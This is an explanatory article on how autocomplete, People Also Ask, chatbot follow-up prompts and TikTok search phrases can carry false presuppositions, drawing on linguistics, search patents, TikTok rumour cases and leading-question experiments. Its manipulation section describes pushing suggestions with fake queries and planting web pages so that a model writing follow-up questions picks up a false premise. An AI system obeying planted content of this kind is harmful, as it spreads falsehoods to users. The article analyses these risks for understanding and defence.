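# False presuppositions in AI-generated suggested queries

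## Suggested queries and the claims a question can carry

A suggested query is a question or search phrase that a search engine, chatbot or app offers for the user to send. Operators, the companies that run these services, offer them to save typing and help people explore a subject, and language models now write a growing share of them. Most are harmless, but some contain a mistake that is easy to miss because the question implies it without stating it.

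A suggested question can have a false presupposition, which means it takes something untrue for granted. In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026) came across the question "Why is metformin banned in the US?" while auditing what Google suggests to people who search for widely prescribed medicines. Metformin is a very common diabetes drug, and the US has not banned it. Nobody can answer the question properly without first correcting the false assumption.

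### Where people meet suggested queries

Autocomplete is the list that drops down from a search field while the user is still typing. Someone who has typed "metformin s" might see "metformin side effects". Jhaver (2026), in *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, describes how the list changes as the user types and how choosing a suggestion leads straight to its results. Google bases its suggestions on real searches and adjusts them for language, location, current trends and the user's history, so two people who type the same letters can see different lists. Miller and Record, in *Responsible epistemic technologies*, a philosophical study of autocomplete, stress that exposure to the suggestions is involuntary. Anyone who looks at the screen while typing reads them.

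People Also Ask (PAA) comes a step later, on Google's results page. It is a box of questions related to the search, and opening one shows a short extract from a web page. The box dates from 2015, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s New ‘People Also Ask’ Suggestions Allow for Deeper Exploration of Topics*, which gives the example of a search about bats. When the user taps "Do bats attack people?", more questions load, among them "Do bats bite you?", and the box can keep growing for as long as the user keeps tapping. *Improving Search and discovery on Google* (Galvez, 2017) presented it as one of several features for discovery, which includes finding information that people "didn't even think to ask about". That aim is reasonable, but it means a PAA question can reach somebody who would never have wondered about the matter.

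A follow-up prompt is a suggested next question that appears after an answer from a chatbot or AI search engine, or beside a post or video. Someone who asks a chatbot what metformin does might then see a button labeled "How long does metformin take to work?" The button looks like a continuation of the answer because it comes from the same service. Someone watching a video may see a prompt without having asked anything.

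An impression is one display of a suggested query to one user, whether or not she clicks it. Impressions matter at least as much as clicks, because a reader can take in the claim inside a question without sending the question.

### Asserting, asking and presupposing

Someone who knows that metformin is not banned can reply "no, it isn't" to the claim "Metformin is banned", and "no" is also a complete and correct answer to "Is metformin banned?" But "no" does not answer "Why is metformin banned?" Any direct answer, such as "because of the side effects", accepts that the drug is banned, so an accurate reader has to reject the question as asked. A reply that tells the user the presupposition is false is a correction.

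The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a definition in the tradition of Peter Strawson, on which one sentence presupposes another if the second must be true for the first to be either true or false. Questions are neither true nor false, but the idea extends to them, since a why-question has a true answer only if the thing it asks about is so. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google answered the title question with "Thomas Edison" in January 2021. Edison was not a linguist, but any other name would have been just as bad, because giving any name implies that some linguist invented the lightbulb.

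The usual check for a presupposition is the negation test, which involves negating a statement and seeing which implications remain. "Doctors have stopped prescribing metformin" and "Doctors have not stopped prescribing metformin" make opposite claims about what doctors do now, but both imply that doctors used to prescribe it. The earlier prescribing is therefore a presupposition, while the first sentence asserts that doctors have stopped.

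The test needs some care with why-questions. Adding "not" to the metformin question produces "Why isn't metformin banned?", which presupposes the opposite of the original. Putting the question inside a statement and negating the outer part avoids this problem. "I know why metformin is banned" and "I don't know why metformin is banned" both presuppose that metformin is banned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also advises trying "if", "maybe" and a question form, since negation alone can mislead. For example, "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not.

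### Triggers

A presupposition usually comes from a particular word or construction, called its trigger. The encyclopedia lists ten kinds of trigger as a small sample. Kim and colleagues worked with six kinds that are common in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The table covers the kinds most likely to matter in a suggested query.

| Trigger | Search-style example | What the reader has to grant |
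|---|---|---|
| "why" | why is metformin banned in the us | The US has banned metformin |
| "when" | when did marie curie discover uranium | Marie Curie discovered uranium |
| "who", "which", "where" | which linguist invented the lightbulb | Some linguist invented the lightbulb |
| "the" | what is the 60 second trick to lower blood pressure | There is such a trick, and only one |
| "stop", "start", "continue" | did einstein stop teaching at harvard | Einstein used to teach at Harvard |
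| "again" | will the us ban metformin again | The US has banned metformin before |
| "discover", "know", "prove" | when was it discovered that the sun rotates | The sun rotates |
| Possessive | what do the colors on ecuador's flag mean | Ecuador has a flag |
| "before", "after", "since" | what did edison do after he invented the telephone | Edison invented the telephone |

The Einstein and Edison lines and the repeat ban are made-up examples; the others come from Kim and colleagues or Xiong and colleagues. Presuppositions are a normal part of language, and most are true. For example, the sun does rotate and Ecuador does have a flag.

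"Why" questions deserve particular suspicion because they presuppose the whole clause that follows, however specific, whereas "Who invented it?" presupposes only that somebody did. Kim and colleagues examined 100 searches that annotators had marked as unanswerable and found 30 with a presupposition that the matching Wikipedia page did not support. The trigger was a question word in 19 cases, "the" in ten and a verb such as "discover" in one. The sample is small and consists of searches people typed, not queries an operator suggested, and a presupposition that one page doesn't support may still be true. Even so, these counts give auditors a reason to check question words first.

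A list of triggers is not enough on its own, though. When the same researchers turned their list into rules for a program, 134 of the 162 presuppositions it produced were valid. The possessive rule, for instance, wrongly turns "bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree.

### Common ground and accommodation

Philosophers of language have an account of how people come to accept things that nobody has told them. It begins with common ground. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines this as whatever all the people in a conversation accept for the purposes of that conversation, believe that the others accept, believe that the others believe they all accept, and so on upwards. In Stalnaker's example Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting: "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Bob had no idea that she had a sister. What happens next takes no noticeable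 time, but it has steps:

1. Bob hears the sentence, and both of them know that he has heard it.
2. Bob knows that people talk this way only when they take the sister's existence for granted. He infers that Alice is treating it as shared background.
3. Alice is bound to know whether she has a sister, so Bob believes it too.
4. Both now accept that the sister exists, and each knows that the other does. She has become common ground without any announcement.

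Bob can even reject what Alice stated and still accept that she has a sister. If he replies that her sister can take a bus, he disputes only the need for the errand.

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, named the process accommodation and contrasted it with baseball. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has made an incorrect play, and the walk does not produce the missing fourth ball. In conversation, when a remark needs a presupposition that is not yet there, the presupposition "springs into existence" and the remark becomes acceptable, provided nobody objects. A listener who says "But France has three kings!" stops the process.

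Accommodation also has limits, which affect which false suggestions do harm. Listeners accept new information as background only if it is neither contentious nor remarkable. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who has to take "my penguin" to the vet, which listeners are less likely to accept without question than "my dog". People are therefore more likely to accept a false presupposition when it is plausible. A pharmacist who reads that metformin is banned will doubt it at once, but a patient who got her first prescription last week knows much less about the drug and may believe it, since governments do sometimes ban drugs.

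The third step is difficult to apply to a suggested query. Bob believes the sister exists because Alice is in a position to know, but an autocomplete suggestion has no comparable speaker. Miller and Record note that software generates suggestions without any person's direct involvement, which sets them apart from testimony. Google tells users that predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", and YouTube's *Find videos faster* has a similar notice. One might conclude that the theory does not apply because there is nobody to accommodate.

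That goes too far, because Google concedes in the same sentence that people might take predictions for assertions, and a question can presuppose a ban without asserting one. Readers can also find a stand-in for Alice. It could be the search engine itself, which the 20 people Jhaver interviewed still trusted more than social media, or it could be the crowd, since the label "People also ask" implies that many others already take the ban as known. But Lewis and Stalnaker were describing people in conversation, and the idea that their account also applies to a reader alone with a list of suggestions is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

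The lack of a speaker more clearly affects how people can object to a presupposition, which is awkward even face to face. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) describes challenging presupposed content as an uncooperative move, and adds that listeners examine such content less closely because it is presented as already known. When a reader thinks a suggestion on a results page is wrong, there is no speaker to hear the objection or retract the claim, and the next user sees it too. Search engines do have ways to report a suggestion, but all of Jhaver's interviewees considered them very hard to find.

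If the user clicks the suggested query, she becomes the one asking a question that presupposes the ban, and the answer either corrects that presupposition or accepts it.

Acceptance in Stalnaker's sense is also weaker than belief. People accept things for the sake of argument, or because disputing them isn't worth the trouble, and drop them afterwards. Only experiments can show how often an accepted presupposition becomes a lasting belief. Psychologists have run many experiments on leading questions, whose wording pushes the respondent towards an answer or a belief.

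### Insinuations, neutral questions and offensive suggestions

Complaints about suggested queries often mix false presuppositions with three other problems, each of which calls for a different test.

An insinuation puts a name next to a damaging word. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, a former first lady of Germany, sued Google for defamation because a search for her name brought up "prostitute" and "escort", as Miller and Record recount. Such suggestions contain no sentence to negate and no presupposition trigger. Readers infer the accusation themselves, which leaves the operator some room to disown it, since "X fraud" might lead to an article about X as the victim of a fraud. "Why did X commit fraud" leaves no such room because it presupposes that X committed one. Bare association can also mislead without accusing anyone. Google used to complete "first woman in space" with "Ride", though Sally Ride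 was only the first American woman in space and Valentina Tereshkova went before her.

A neutral question raises a claim and leaves it open. One example that Xiong and colleagues collected is "Is ibuprofen an antibiotic?", which a plain "no" answers. Neutral questions can still introduce ideas. American parents google "Is my daughter overweight?" twice as often as they ask it about a son, according to figures that Miller and Record cite, and the two philosophers worry that autocomplete suggests the thought to parents who had never had it. But a good answer to a neutral question doesn't have to correct a premise, so an audit that counts such questions as false presuppositions will overstate the problem.

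Offensive suggestions are objectionable whether or not they contain a factual error. In 2013 a UN Women advertising campaign used real Google completions such as "Women shouldn't have rights", which expresses a view about how things ought to be and presupposes no false fact. The categories can overlap. Another real completion, "Why do Jews have big noses", is offensive and also presents a stereotype as fact. A filter for hateful language might well catch it, but the metformin question would pass because none of its words are offensive. Google's published rules for autocomplete bar hateful content, medically hazardous health claims and disparaging terms attached to named people, but they have no separate category for false presuppositions.

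Planting a false presupposition means putting one in front of a reader, by accident or on purpose. A group that floods a search engine with the same query can put the same words on the screen as a language model that garbles a news story, and the reader is equally likely to notice the mistake in both cases. Planting is therefore broader than manipulation, a term Garassino and colleagues reserve for communication that benefits the speaker at the hearer's expense.

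## How false presuppositions get into suggestions

A suggestion system may repeat a question that somebody has already typed, along with any false premise in it. It may also write a new question and add a false premise that no person had in mind. The big search engines now do both, and users can't tell from the screen which method produced a suggestion.

### How operators produce suggestions

The simplest form of autocomplete searches a log of earlier queries for those that start with the letters the user has typed, then ranks them mainly by how often people have sent them. In an example from Google, someone who types "best star trek" might see "best star trek series" because many others have searched for it. A sudden rise in interest can lift a newer query above one that is more common overall.

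None of the ranking factors Google lists has to do with truth. According to Google's help page, one of its filters removes predictions that are unlikely to lead to reliable pages, "such as unconfirmed rumors after a news event". But that filter is based on the pages a query leads to, and a search for why metformin is banned may well bring up reliable pages about metformin.

Google can suggest a complete query that nobody has typed before, even though each part of it is common. When a query gets long, Google may predict only the next part of it. Few people search for "the name of the thing at the front" of something, but many search for "the front of a ship", so Google can offer "of a ship" as an ending. According to the help page, single words and phrases may also come from "word patterns found across the web". YouTube also uses "possible search terms" in addition to other people's searches.

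Microsoft went further in 2020, when it added a text-generating model to Bing's autocomplete, as it announced in *Introducing the next wave of AI at Scale innovations in Bing*. The model writes whole phrases while the user types, so the suggestions are "not limited to previously seen data", according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft details how it improved Bing's autosuggest recommendations with AI* (2020). Google announced a redesigned search box on May 19, 2026, as Axios reported that day in *Google unveils broad new push to put AI everywhere* (2026). In its own post, *A new era for AI Search*, Google promises "AI-powered suggestions that go beyond autocomplete" but doesn't explain how it composes them. Neither the post nor the help page gives the share of suggestions that a model writes.

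For People Also Ask, a patent that Google filed in 2013 contains a detailed recipe. Matias, Keysar and colleagues (2015), in *Generating related questions for search queries*, use a search for "lichen planus", a skin condition, as their example. The method works roughly like this:

1. The search engine finds pages that match the search.
2. For each page, it looks up earlier searches that led people to click on that page and keeps the most frequent ones.
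3. It compares these with a database of earlier searches in question form and takes out the questions that match.
4. It ranks the questions, for instance by how often people have sent them. If two questions led people to click on enough of the same pages, it treats them as equivalent and can keep only the more popular wording.

The last step could also introduce false presuppositions, a problem the inventors don't discuss. "Is metformin banned?" and "Why is metformin banned?" probably lead people to click on the same pages. A system that merges questions based on clicks could treat them as the same question and display the "why" version if more people typed it.

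The patent also covers generating additional questions by inserting a common search into a template. A template such as "What is the cure for ...?" (an invented example) would produce a false presupposition for every disease that has no cure. The commentary *Google's related questions patent* says that PAA questions may also come from question-and-answer websites, where anyone can post a question with a false presupposition.

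A later Google patent, filed in 2018, replaces much of this lookup with a model. According to Gabe's summary in *People Also Search For, Or Do They Always?*, the model writes variations on a search, including follow-up questions, even for previously unseen searches. Gabe thinks Google could use it for PAA, but that is his inference, and companies patent many things they never deploy.

Google's guide to its results page describes related searches as ones "that other people have done", but says only that People Also Ask (PAA) questions are related to the user's search. Bing has used text-generating models to help with People Also Ask since 2020, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing applies AI and natural language models to autosuggest, People Also Ask*. A 2024 Search Engine Roundtable headline said that Bing's box may include AI-generated content, which could mean the questions, the answers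 or both.

Follow-up prompts rely on a model from the start. In *ConSearcher*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a research chatbot for searching Reddit communities and modeled its main features on commercial tools such as Bing's Copilot Search. The program retrieves the five passages from posts and comments that are closest in meaning to the user's question. A language model then uses these passages and the conversation so far to write an answer and recommend three further questions. As the researchers describe it, the pipeline has no separate step that checks what those three questions take for granted.

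A shopping assistant can similarly generate suggested questions from the shopper's query and the products it has found. A question based on one product may then assume a feature that the others lack.

### Rumors in the search logs

A log records which questions people typed but not why. Someone who believes a rumor, someone who wants to debunk it and someone who is puzzled by it all add one to the same count.

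In *COVID19 is_*, Houli, Radford and Singh (2021) recorded the predictions Google offered after "coronavirus is" and two similar openings in 76 countries, on 35 days between March and May 2020. About 24% of the predictions (5,056 of 21,133) matched the researchers' keywords for conspiracy theories, and the most common match was "man-made". The share ranged from zero to 38% across countries.

That 24% is probably too high as a measure of falsehood. The keywords included "not bad" and "political", and the researchers mention that the US government was investigating a possible laboratory leak. They also counted the same line again for each country and day it appeared. The completed lines were statements, such as "coronavirus is man-made", rather than questions with a false presupposition, though both get from a search log into suggestions in the same way. Google displayed many of these lines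 in the same months that its chief executive wrote that staff were working "around the clock" against conspiracy theories and misinformation.

New and rare queries are the easiest to distort. In their overview *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (2020), Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues at Microsoft looked at 18 months of Google searches about the politician Maxine Waters and the commentator Tucker Carlson. Derogatory searches about them jumped after bad news and often overtook neutral ones. If a system ranks suggestions by recent search counts, a derogatory suggestion can replace a neutral one until the spike is no longer in the period being counted.

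For a rare query, the system has few alternatives. Hazen and colleagues link this to data voids, topics on which little or no reliable material exists. A few people with the same mistaken idea may be enough to put that idea among the suggestions.

### The feedback loop and the pull of clicks

Once a question with a false presupposition is suggested, users' selections can keep it on the list. Hiemstra (2020) calls this a destructive feedback loop in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*. Some users select the suggestion, perhaps only because it confuses or stuns them. The system logs each selection as a search and later treats the question as popular, with no step that flags it as a bad one.

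Hiemstra argues for this loop but doesn't measure it. His closest evidence is a comparison by Seth Stephens-Davidowitz. Google removed the suggestion "are Jews evil" in 2016, and people asked such questions about 10% less often in the following 12 months than in the 12 months before. The comparison has no control group, and public interest may have changed for other reasons. If the removal caused the whole drop, the suggestion had been producing about one in ten of these searches, and most of the demand existed without it. The share could be much larger for a question that hardly anybody asks unprompted, since a few clicks on the suggestion would then outnumber the original searches.

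Ranking by clicks may also favor startling premises. A patient who takes metformin has more reason to tap "Why is metformin banned?" than "How does metformin work?", because the first question implies bad news she has missed. Operators also have a commercial interest in taps. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (Annabell, Gorwa and colleagues, 2025) points out that TikTok sells advertising on its search results and that one of its payment schemes for creators is based partly on a video's value to search. This gives TikTok a reason to prefer phrases that people tap, but it doesn't show that people tap false phrases more often than true ones.

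### A pregnancy loss and an illness on TikTok

TikTok places ready-made search phrases under videos and at the top of their comments. In early 2023 Elyse Myers, a popular creator, had just announced that she was expecting her second child. Jen Hamilton, a labor and delivery nurse, then posted a video of herself close to tears in her car after a terrible shift. She didn't say what had happened or mention Myers. TikTok displayed the phrase "Elyse Myers Pregnancy Loss" under the video, as Centennial World's *The TikTok Search Bar* (2023) recounts.

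There had been no loss, but viewers took TikTok's suggested phrase for sad news they had missed, according to Lindsay in *TikTok's suggested search problem*. Hamilton posted a second video asking people not to question Myers about it, and Myers wrote in the comments, "Baby is healthy!" The phrase later became just "elyse myers". Hamilton's video had more than four million views by the time Schroeder's *Is TikTok's search bar creating more drama?* was published, but that isn't the number of people who saw the false phrase, because the phrase changed along the way.

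The phrase has no verb, so the negation test doesn't apply to it directly. But most readers will read it as "Elyse Myers's pregnancy loss", and the possessive is a presupposition trigger. The video made this reading more convincing because it showed a nurse who works with births crying, and the phrase beneath her appeared to explain why.

A TikTok spokesperson told Business Insider that an algorithm chooses the suggested phrases by relevance and engagement. *Why TikTok's suggested search terms are spreading influencer drama* (2024) reports that the company uses AI to identify conversations around a video, for example by scanning the comments or looking at what people search for after watching. Either method could have picked up a wrong guess if a few viewers wondered in the comments whether the tears were about Myers, or left the video to search for news of her. And if TikTok counts a tap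 on the phrase as a search after watching, every worried viewer who tapped it made it look more relevant.

That account is a reconstruction that nobody outside TikTok can check. TikTok tells creators that the phrases depend on a "variety of factors" but identifies only those two. Annabell and colleagues could not establish whether descriptions or audio transcripts also affect them.

Another creator, Landon Romano, found "Landon Romano HIV" under several of his videos. He does not have HIV and had never suspected that he did. He said TikTok had not dealt with the matter, although he had contacted the company and his followers had reported the phrase. The phrase implies that he has HIV without stating it, and readers can still draw that false conclusion. Romano, who is gay, objected to it as defamatory and discriminatory.

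In a similar case, the phrase "Summer Fox transgender" appeared on the creator Summer Fox's videos, though she is not transgender. She suspected it came from a rumor in her comments after someone with a large following had made videos about her. That explanation fits the first of TikTok's two signals.

A suggested phrase can be irrelevant to a video without being false. "Christian Vierling rehab" appeared on an unrelated comic video about inviting a new partner to a party, but Vierling had spoken publicly about his rehabilitation. An audit should record irrelevance and falsehood separately, because a system could fix irrelevance by matching phrases to videos more closely and still display rumors.

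These cases came to light because the people concerned complained, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Annabell and colleagues sampled more systematically, collecting 259 phrases from 110 videos posted between January and July 2024 by the ten most-followed Dutch influencers on TikTok. Many of the phrases concerned the creators' private lives. On one day, 18 of the 23 phrases on Nilab Kar's videos were about her relationships, although the videos did not mention a partner. The researchers did not check how many of the phrases were false, but their sample suggests that TikTok was still suggesting searches based on gossip more than a year after the Myers case.

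### Premises from a language model

A model that writes follow-up prompts reads the user's earlier messages, which may contain a mistake. Suppose a patient types, "Now that metformin is banned, what else can I take?" A chatbot might list some other drugs and then offer a button that reads "When did the metformin ban start?" The button repeats her mistake in the service's own words, so she may reasonably take it as confirmation. The research chatbot described above could make the same error, because it gives the whole conversation to the model that writes the next questions.

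A retrieved page can supply a false premise in the same way. Wu and colleagues' program draws on Reddit posts and comments, which offer personal experience but no guarantee of accuracy. If someone posts that a pharmacy stopped selling metformin because of a ban, the model can write a question that assumes the ban is real. The user then sees the question without the poster's name or the replies that disagreed, clues that would have made her cautious.

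Models can also produce a premise that is in neither the conversation nor the sources. Google's inventors evidently considered this, since their system looks for answers to each new variation, partly to detect "potentially fake" ones, as Gabe notes. This check would catch a question that has no answer, but it is weaker against one that has a false premise and gets an answer anyway, as when Google named Thomas Edison as the linguist who invented the lightbulb.

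A suggested question with a false presupposition may lead to others, because once the user clicks it, it becomes part of the conversation the model uses to write the next suggestions. Something similar may happen in PAA, where such questions cluster along the paths that users click.

### Deliberate manipulation

Anyone who can send enough fake queries can try to push a phrase into autocomplete. *Game of Missuggestions* (Wang, Mi and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2018) was the first large-scale study of the practice. In one example, a person typing "online backup free download" into Google in May 2017 saw the name of a program that installed unwanted advertising software. Businesses were selling this kind of promotion as a service.

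The researchers had no access to search logs, so they looked for manipulation in the suggestions themselves. Their software first compared the meaning of what a user types with the meaning of the suggestion, since a paid-for product name often fits the search badly. This reduced 114 million suggestions to about one million suspicious ones. The researchers reasoned that faking queries is easier than getting many relevant pages into a search engine's index, so the software then examined the search results for the suspicious suggestions.

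This test flagged more than 383,000 suggestions on Google, Bing and Yahoo as manipulated. On Google they made up at least 0.48% of the suggestions collected, or about one in 200, and they typically lasted 34 days. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the software, and the researchers had only 150 confirmed cases of manipulation to learn from. The figure is also too old to indicate today's rate. Above all, it doesn't measure false presuppositions. The researchers estimated that about 95% of what they detected involved little-known products, and a product name can be unwelcome without presupposing anything false.

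AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* reports that some companies pay workers small sums to search for chosen terms by hand to push an embarrassing suggestion down the list. On TikTok, users can also influence suggestions through comments. During the 2024 Super Bowl halftime show, users tried to draw attention to the accounts of the Palestinian journalists Bisan Owda and Motaz Azaiza by repeatedly posting comments about them, and "Bisan and Motaz NFL" became a recommended search. Annabell and colleagues also cite reports that people used TikTok's search phrases to promote candidates in Romania's annulled presidential election.

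A system that reads web pages before it writes a question can also take a false premise from a page that somebody planted for that purpose. A data void makes this easier because few other pages contradict the planted one. Attacks are also hard to recognize. Hazen and colleagues say it is often unclear whether a derogatory suggestion comes from a coordinated campaign or from many people who independently dislike the same person.

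### Do suggestions only mirror what people ask?

Operators often respond to complaints by attributing the suggestions to their users. Google says that its predictions "reflect real searches", and TikTok presents its phrases as a reflection of what viewers are saying. Some researchers have accepted this idea. Houli and colleagues quote an earlier study that calls Google "a mere reflection of what people wish to know". Courts have had mixed responses to this defence, but its factual accuracy depends on how the system produced the suggestion.

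A suggestion is most likely to reflect what people have searched for when it is a complete query taken from a log. When Google offered "coronavirus is man-made", real people had very probably typed those words. Even so, the list of suggestions is a poor guide to what the public wants to know. Google warns that autocomplete doesn't simply display the most common queries. The log also contains fake queries, as well as clicks that the suggestions themselves produced. People who search for a rumor don't necessarily believe it, although the suggestion may reach others who had never heard it.

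The defence is weaker when Google joins a common ending to an unusual beginning. People did search for the parts, but perhaps nobody asked the whole question, and combining the parts can create a presupposition. Many people ask about metformin and many ask why some drug is banned, without anyone having asked why metformin is banned.

Newly written questions don't always reflect what people have asked. In 2020, Microsoft specifically set out to go beyond earlier searches, and a chatbot's follow-up prompt may use details that exist only in one conversation. A model that learned from millions of real queries, as the one in Google's 2018 patent can, writes questions that sound like ones people ask, but this doesn't mean that anybody asked a particular question or believed its premise.

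Outsiders usually can't tell where a suggested question came from. The question about the metformin ban could have come from a rumor in the log, a merger of two wordings, a template or a model, and it would look the same on Google's page. An operator that keeps the records can check whether people were already asking a question by counting how many typed it before the system first displayed it. Some model-written questions would pass this check, since plenty of people have surely typed "how long does metformin take to work" unprompted, but a question about a ban that one confused patient mentioned to a chatbot probably would not.

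## What leading questions do to memory, judgment and survey answers

A false presupposition in a suggested query does most of its harm when readers come to believe it. Psychologists have studied this kind of effect since the 1970s, mostly by asking people leading questions about a filmed accident or a stranger. In their experiments, a false presupposition usually misled a minority of people, and it had much less effect when they had a reason to distrust the question.

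### Memories of things that weren't there

Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed 150 students a short video of a car accident and then gave them ten questions about it. She asked half the students how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", although the video contained no barn. The other half got the same question without the barn. A week later she asked everyone, "Did you see a barn?" Thirteen of the 75 students whose earlier question had mentioned a barn said yes (17.3%), compared with two of the other 75 (2.7%).

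The 13 may have just remembered the word "barn" from the questionnaire, in which case a neutral question would be just as misleading. To test this, Loftus showed another 150 students a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group of 50 answered questions with false presuppositions, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Another group answered neutral versions, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Both groups also answered 40 filler questions, and a third group answered only those. A week later, all three groups answered the neutral versions. The table shows the share who said yes, which was always a mistake because nothing they were asked about was in the film.

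| Thing asked about | No earlier question | Earlier neutral question | Earlier false presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the beginning | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Center line on the country road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Questions with a false presupposition produced almost twice as many errors as neutral ones, so a question's wording matters as well as its topic. The difference between asking a neutral question and asking none was not statistically significant, but this does not show that neutral questions are harmless.

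All five error rates rose by six to ten percentage points, and groups of 50 are too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

A man was pushing the carriage, but a quarter of the students who had read nothing about a woman still remembered one, presumably because they expected one. The false presupposition that a woman was pushing it added 28 points to that figure, the largest increase of the five. This fits the idea that people accept a presupposition more readily when it is plausible.

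False presuppositions can also shift a memory without replacing it. In another of Loftus's experiments, 40 students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Half then answered a question that mentioned "the four demonstrators", and the other half answered one that mentioned twelve. A week later, the first group remembered 6.4 demonstrators on average and the second 8.85. Only 10% of each group gave the number from their question, and the difference remained when Loftus excluded those students.

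Changing one word in a question can change how people answer it. Loftus describes a study she ran with Guido Zanni, in which 100 students watched a film of a multiple-car accident. Some of the questions began "Did you see the ...", as in "Did you see the broken headlight?", and others began "Did you see a ...". Students who read "the" were more likely to report having seen the object, whether or not it was in the film. The study measured answers to the leading questions, so it doesn't show a lasting change in memory.

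Loftus proposed that people picture the scene while working out their answer. If they accept that the car passed a barn, they add one to the picture, and a week later they remember the picture. Another explanation is that people remember the barn but forget where they got it from. *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* calls this a failure of source monitoring, the process of working out where a memory came from. It also reports that many studies have replicated the broader misinformation effect, in which false details supplied after an event turn up in people's accounts of it.

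A "yes" doesn't prove that a memory has changed. A student who never noticed the roadside may be trusting the question. That distinction matters a great deal in court, but less for a suggested query, because the reader ends up with the false belief either way.

### Who seems to be asking

Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, suspected that these results depended on the laboratory questions having no identified source. They showed 106 students six slides of a staged collision and gave each student one of three questionnaires. One asked whether "the bushes on the southeast corner" could have blocked a driver's view, although there were no bushes. The control version asked whether "anything" on the corner could have done so. The third also asked about the bushes, but stated at the top that a lawyer for the driver who caused the accident had prepared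 the questions.

Two days later, the students answered direct questions about four such false details. Students whose questionnaire named no author accepted 24% of the details, compared with 11% in the control group. Students who saw the lawyer's name on the questions accepted 14%, which was not reliably different from the control group.

The researchers got a similar result when they put three false presuppositions in a written account of the accident and tested 111 high school students straight afterwards. Students who thought the account came from an innocent bystander accepted 37% of the false details. Those who thought it came from the driver at fault accepted 26%, and those whose account contained no false presuppositions accepted 19%. Again, the distrusted source did not differ reliably from the control, but its figure was slightly higher than the control's in both experiments, so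 a small effect may remain.

Dodd and Bradshaw conclude that presuppositions distort memory when they arrive "as though they come from heaven", with no speaker whose motives a listener might question. They meant this as a criticism of laboratory studies, because people in ordinary conversation usually know who is talking. The description also fits autocomplete suggestions, which appear without an identifiable speaker.

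### Impressions of other people

Leading questions can also affect what bystanders think of the person being questioned. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, recorded interviews in which one woman questioned another. One set of questions treated the respondent as an extrovert ("What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?"). The other set treated her as an introvert, for instance by asking about a time when she had felt left out. Then 155 male students rated how outgoing the respondent was, from 1 to 7.

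Some of the men heard only the questions. They rated her 4.98 on average after the extrovert questions and 3.77 after the introvert ones, compared with 4.40 from men who heard no interview. Men who also heard her answers rated her 5.25 and 3.66, respectively. There was no reliable difference between the effect of the questions alone and the effect of the full interview.

The listeners who heard only the questions recognized that the questions were biased, and the more bias a listener saw, the more extreme his impression tended to be. Swann and colleagues suggest that the men took the bias as evidence that the interviewer already knew something about the person. If so, readers who notice that a suggested query is loaded may likewise assume that its presupposition has some basis.

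A second experiment, with 198 men, tested this explanation. The researchers told half of them that the interviewer had never met the respondent and had drawn her questions at random from a fishbowl. The effect disappeared among men who were told this and heard only the questions. They rated the respondent 4.10 after the extrovert questions and 4.12 after the introvert ones. Men who were not told this gave ratings of 5.05 and 3.74.

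The fishbowl did not protect men who could also hear the answers. They rated the respondent 4.76 after extrovert questions and 3.81 after introvert ones, because her replies seemed to confirm the premise. Most people can recall both lively and shy moments, so they can cooperate with either set. Swann and colleagues re-examined 40 interviews from an earlier study and found that respondents had accepted the premise of a leading question 97% of the time, whether or not they had the trait. An answer that accepts a false presupposition may therefore mislead people who would have dismissed the question by itself.

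Accusations might work differently from a mild trait like introversion. In 1981, Daniel Wegner and three colleagues tested accusations in news headlines. According to Swann and colleagues' summary, readers tended to think the person named was guilty whether the headline asked about the wrongdoing or denied it. Outright accusations were more persuasive than questions, but questions still left a negative impression, even when the source had little credibility.

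That last result seems to conflict with Dodd and Bradshaw's, but the sources differ. A disreputable newspaper may still have heard something, whereas a lawyer for the driver at fault has an obvious motive to mislead. The result about headlines also matters for audits, because a question such as "Did Maxwell strike his teacher?" can damage Maxwell's reputation even though it is neutral in form.

Later studies of rumor and innuendo found similar effects. In two experiments described in *Rape Rumors*, students read about an increase in sexual assaults at an unfamiliar college, presented as a fact, a rumor or a rumor that had been denied. Students who read the rumor or the denied rumor were more worried about the college than a control group, but less worried than students who read the increase as fact. In a study of news coverage with around 1,000 people, Benjamin Lyons, Vittorio Merola and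 Jason Reifler of the University of Exeter found that implication alone significantly increased belief in false claims, according to *Innuendo and pointing suspicion in news coverage can fuel conspiracy theories* (2018).

### Survey answers

The wording of survey questions also affects what people report about their own lives. Loftus interviewed 40 people who believed they were taking part in market research on headache products. She asked some of them, "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" and they reported an average of 2.2 a week. Others were asked the same question with "occasionally" instead of "frequently", and they reported an average of 0.7.

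The example answers had an effect too. When Loftus asked how many other headache products people had tried and offered "1? 2? 3?" as examples, the average answer was 3.3, compared with 5.2 when the examples were "1? 5? 10?" Few people keep count, so respondents may have used the examples as a hint about what was normal.

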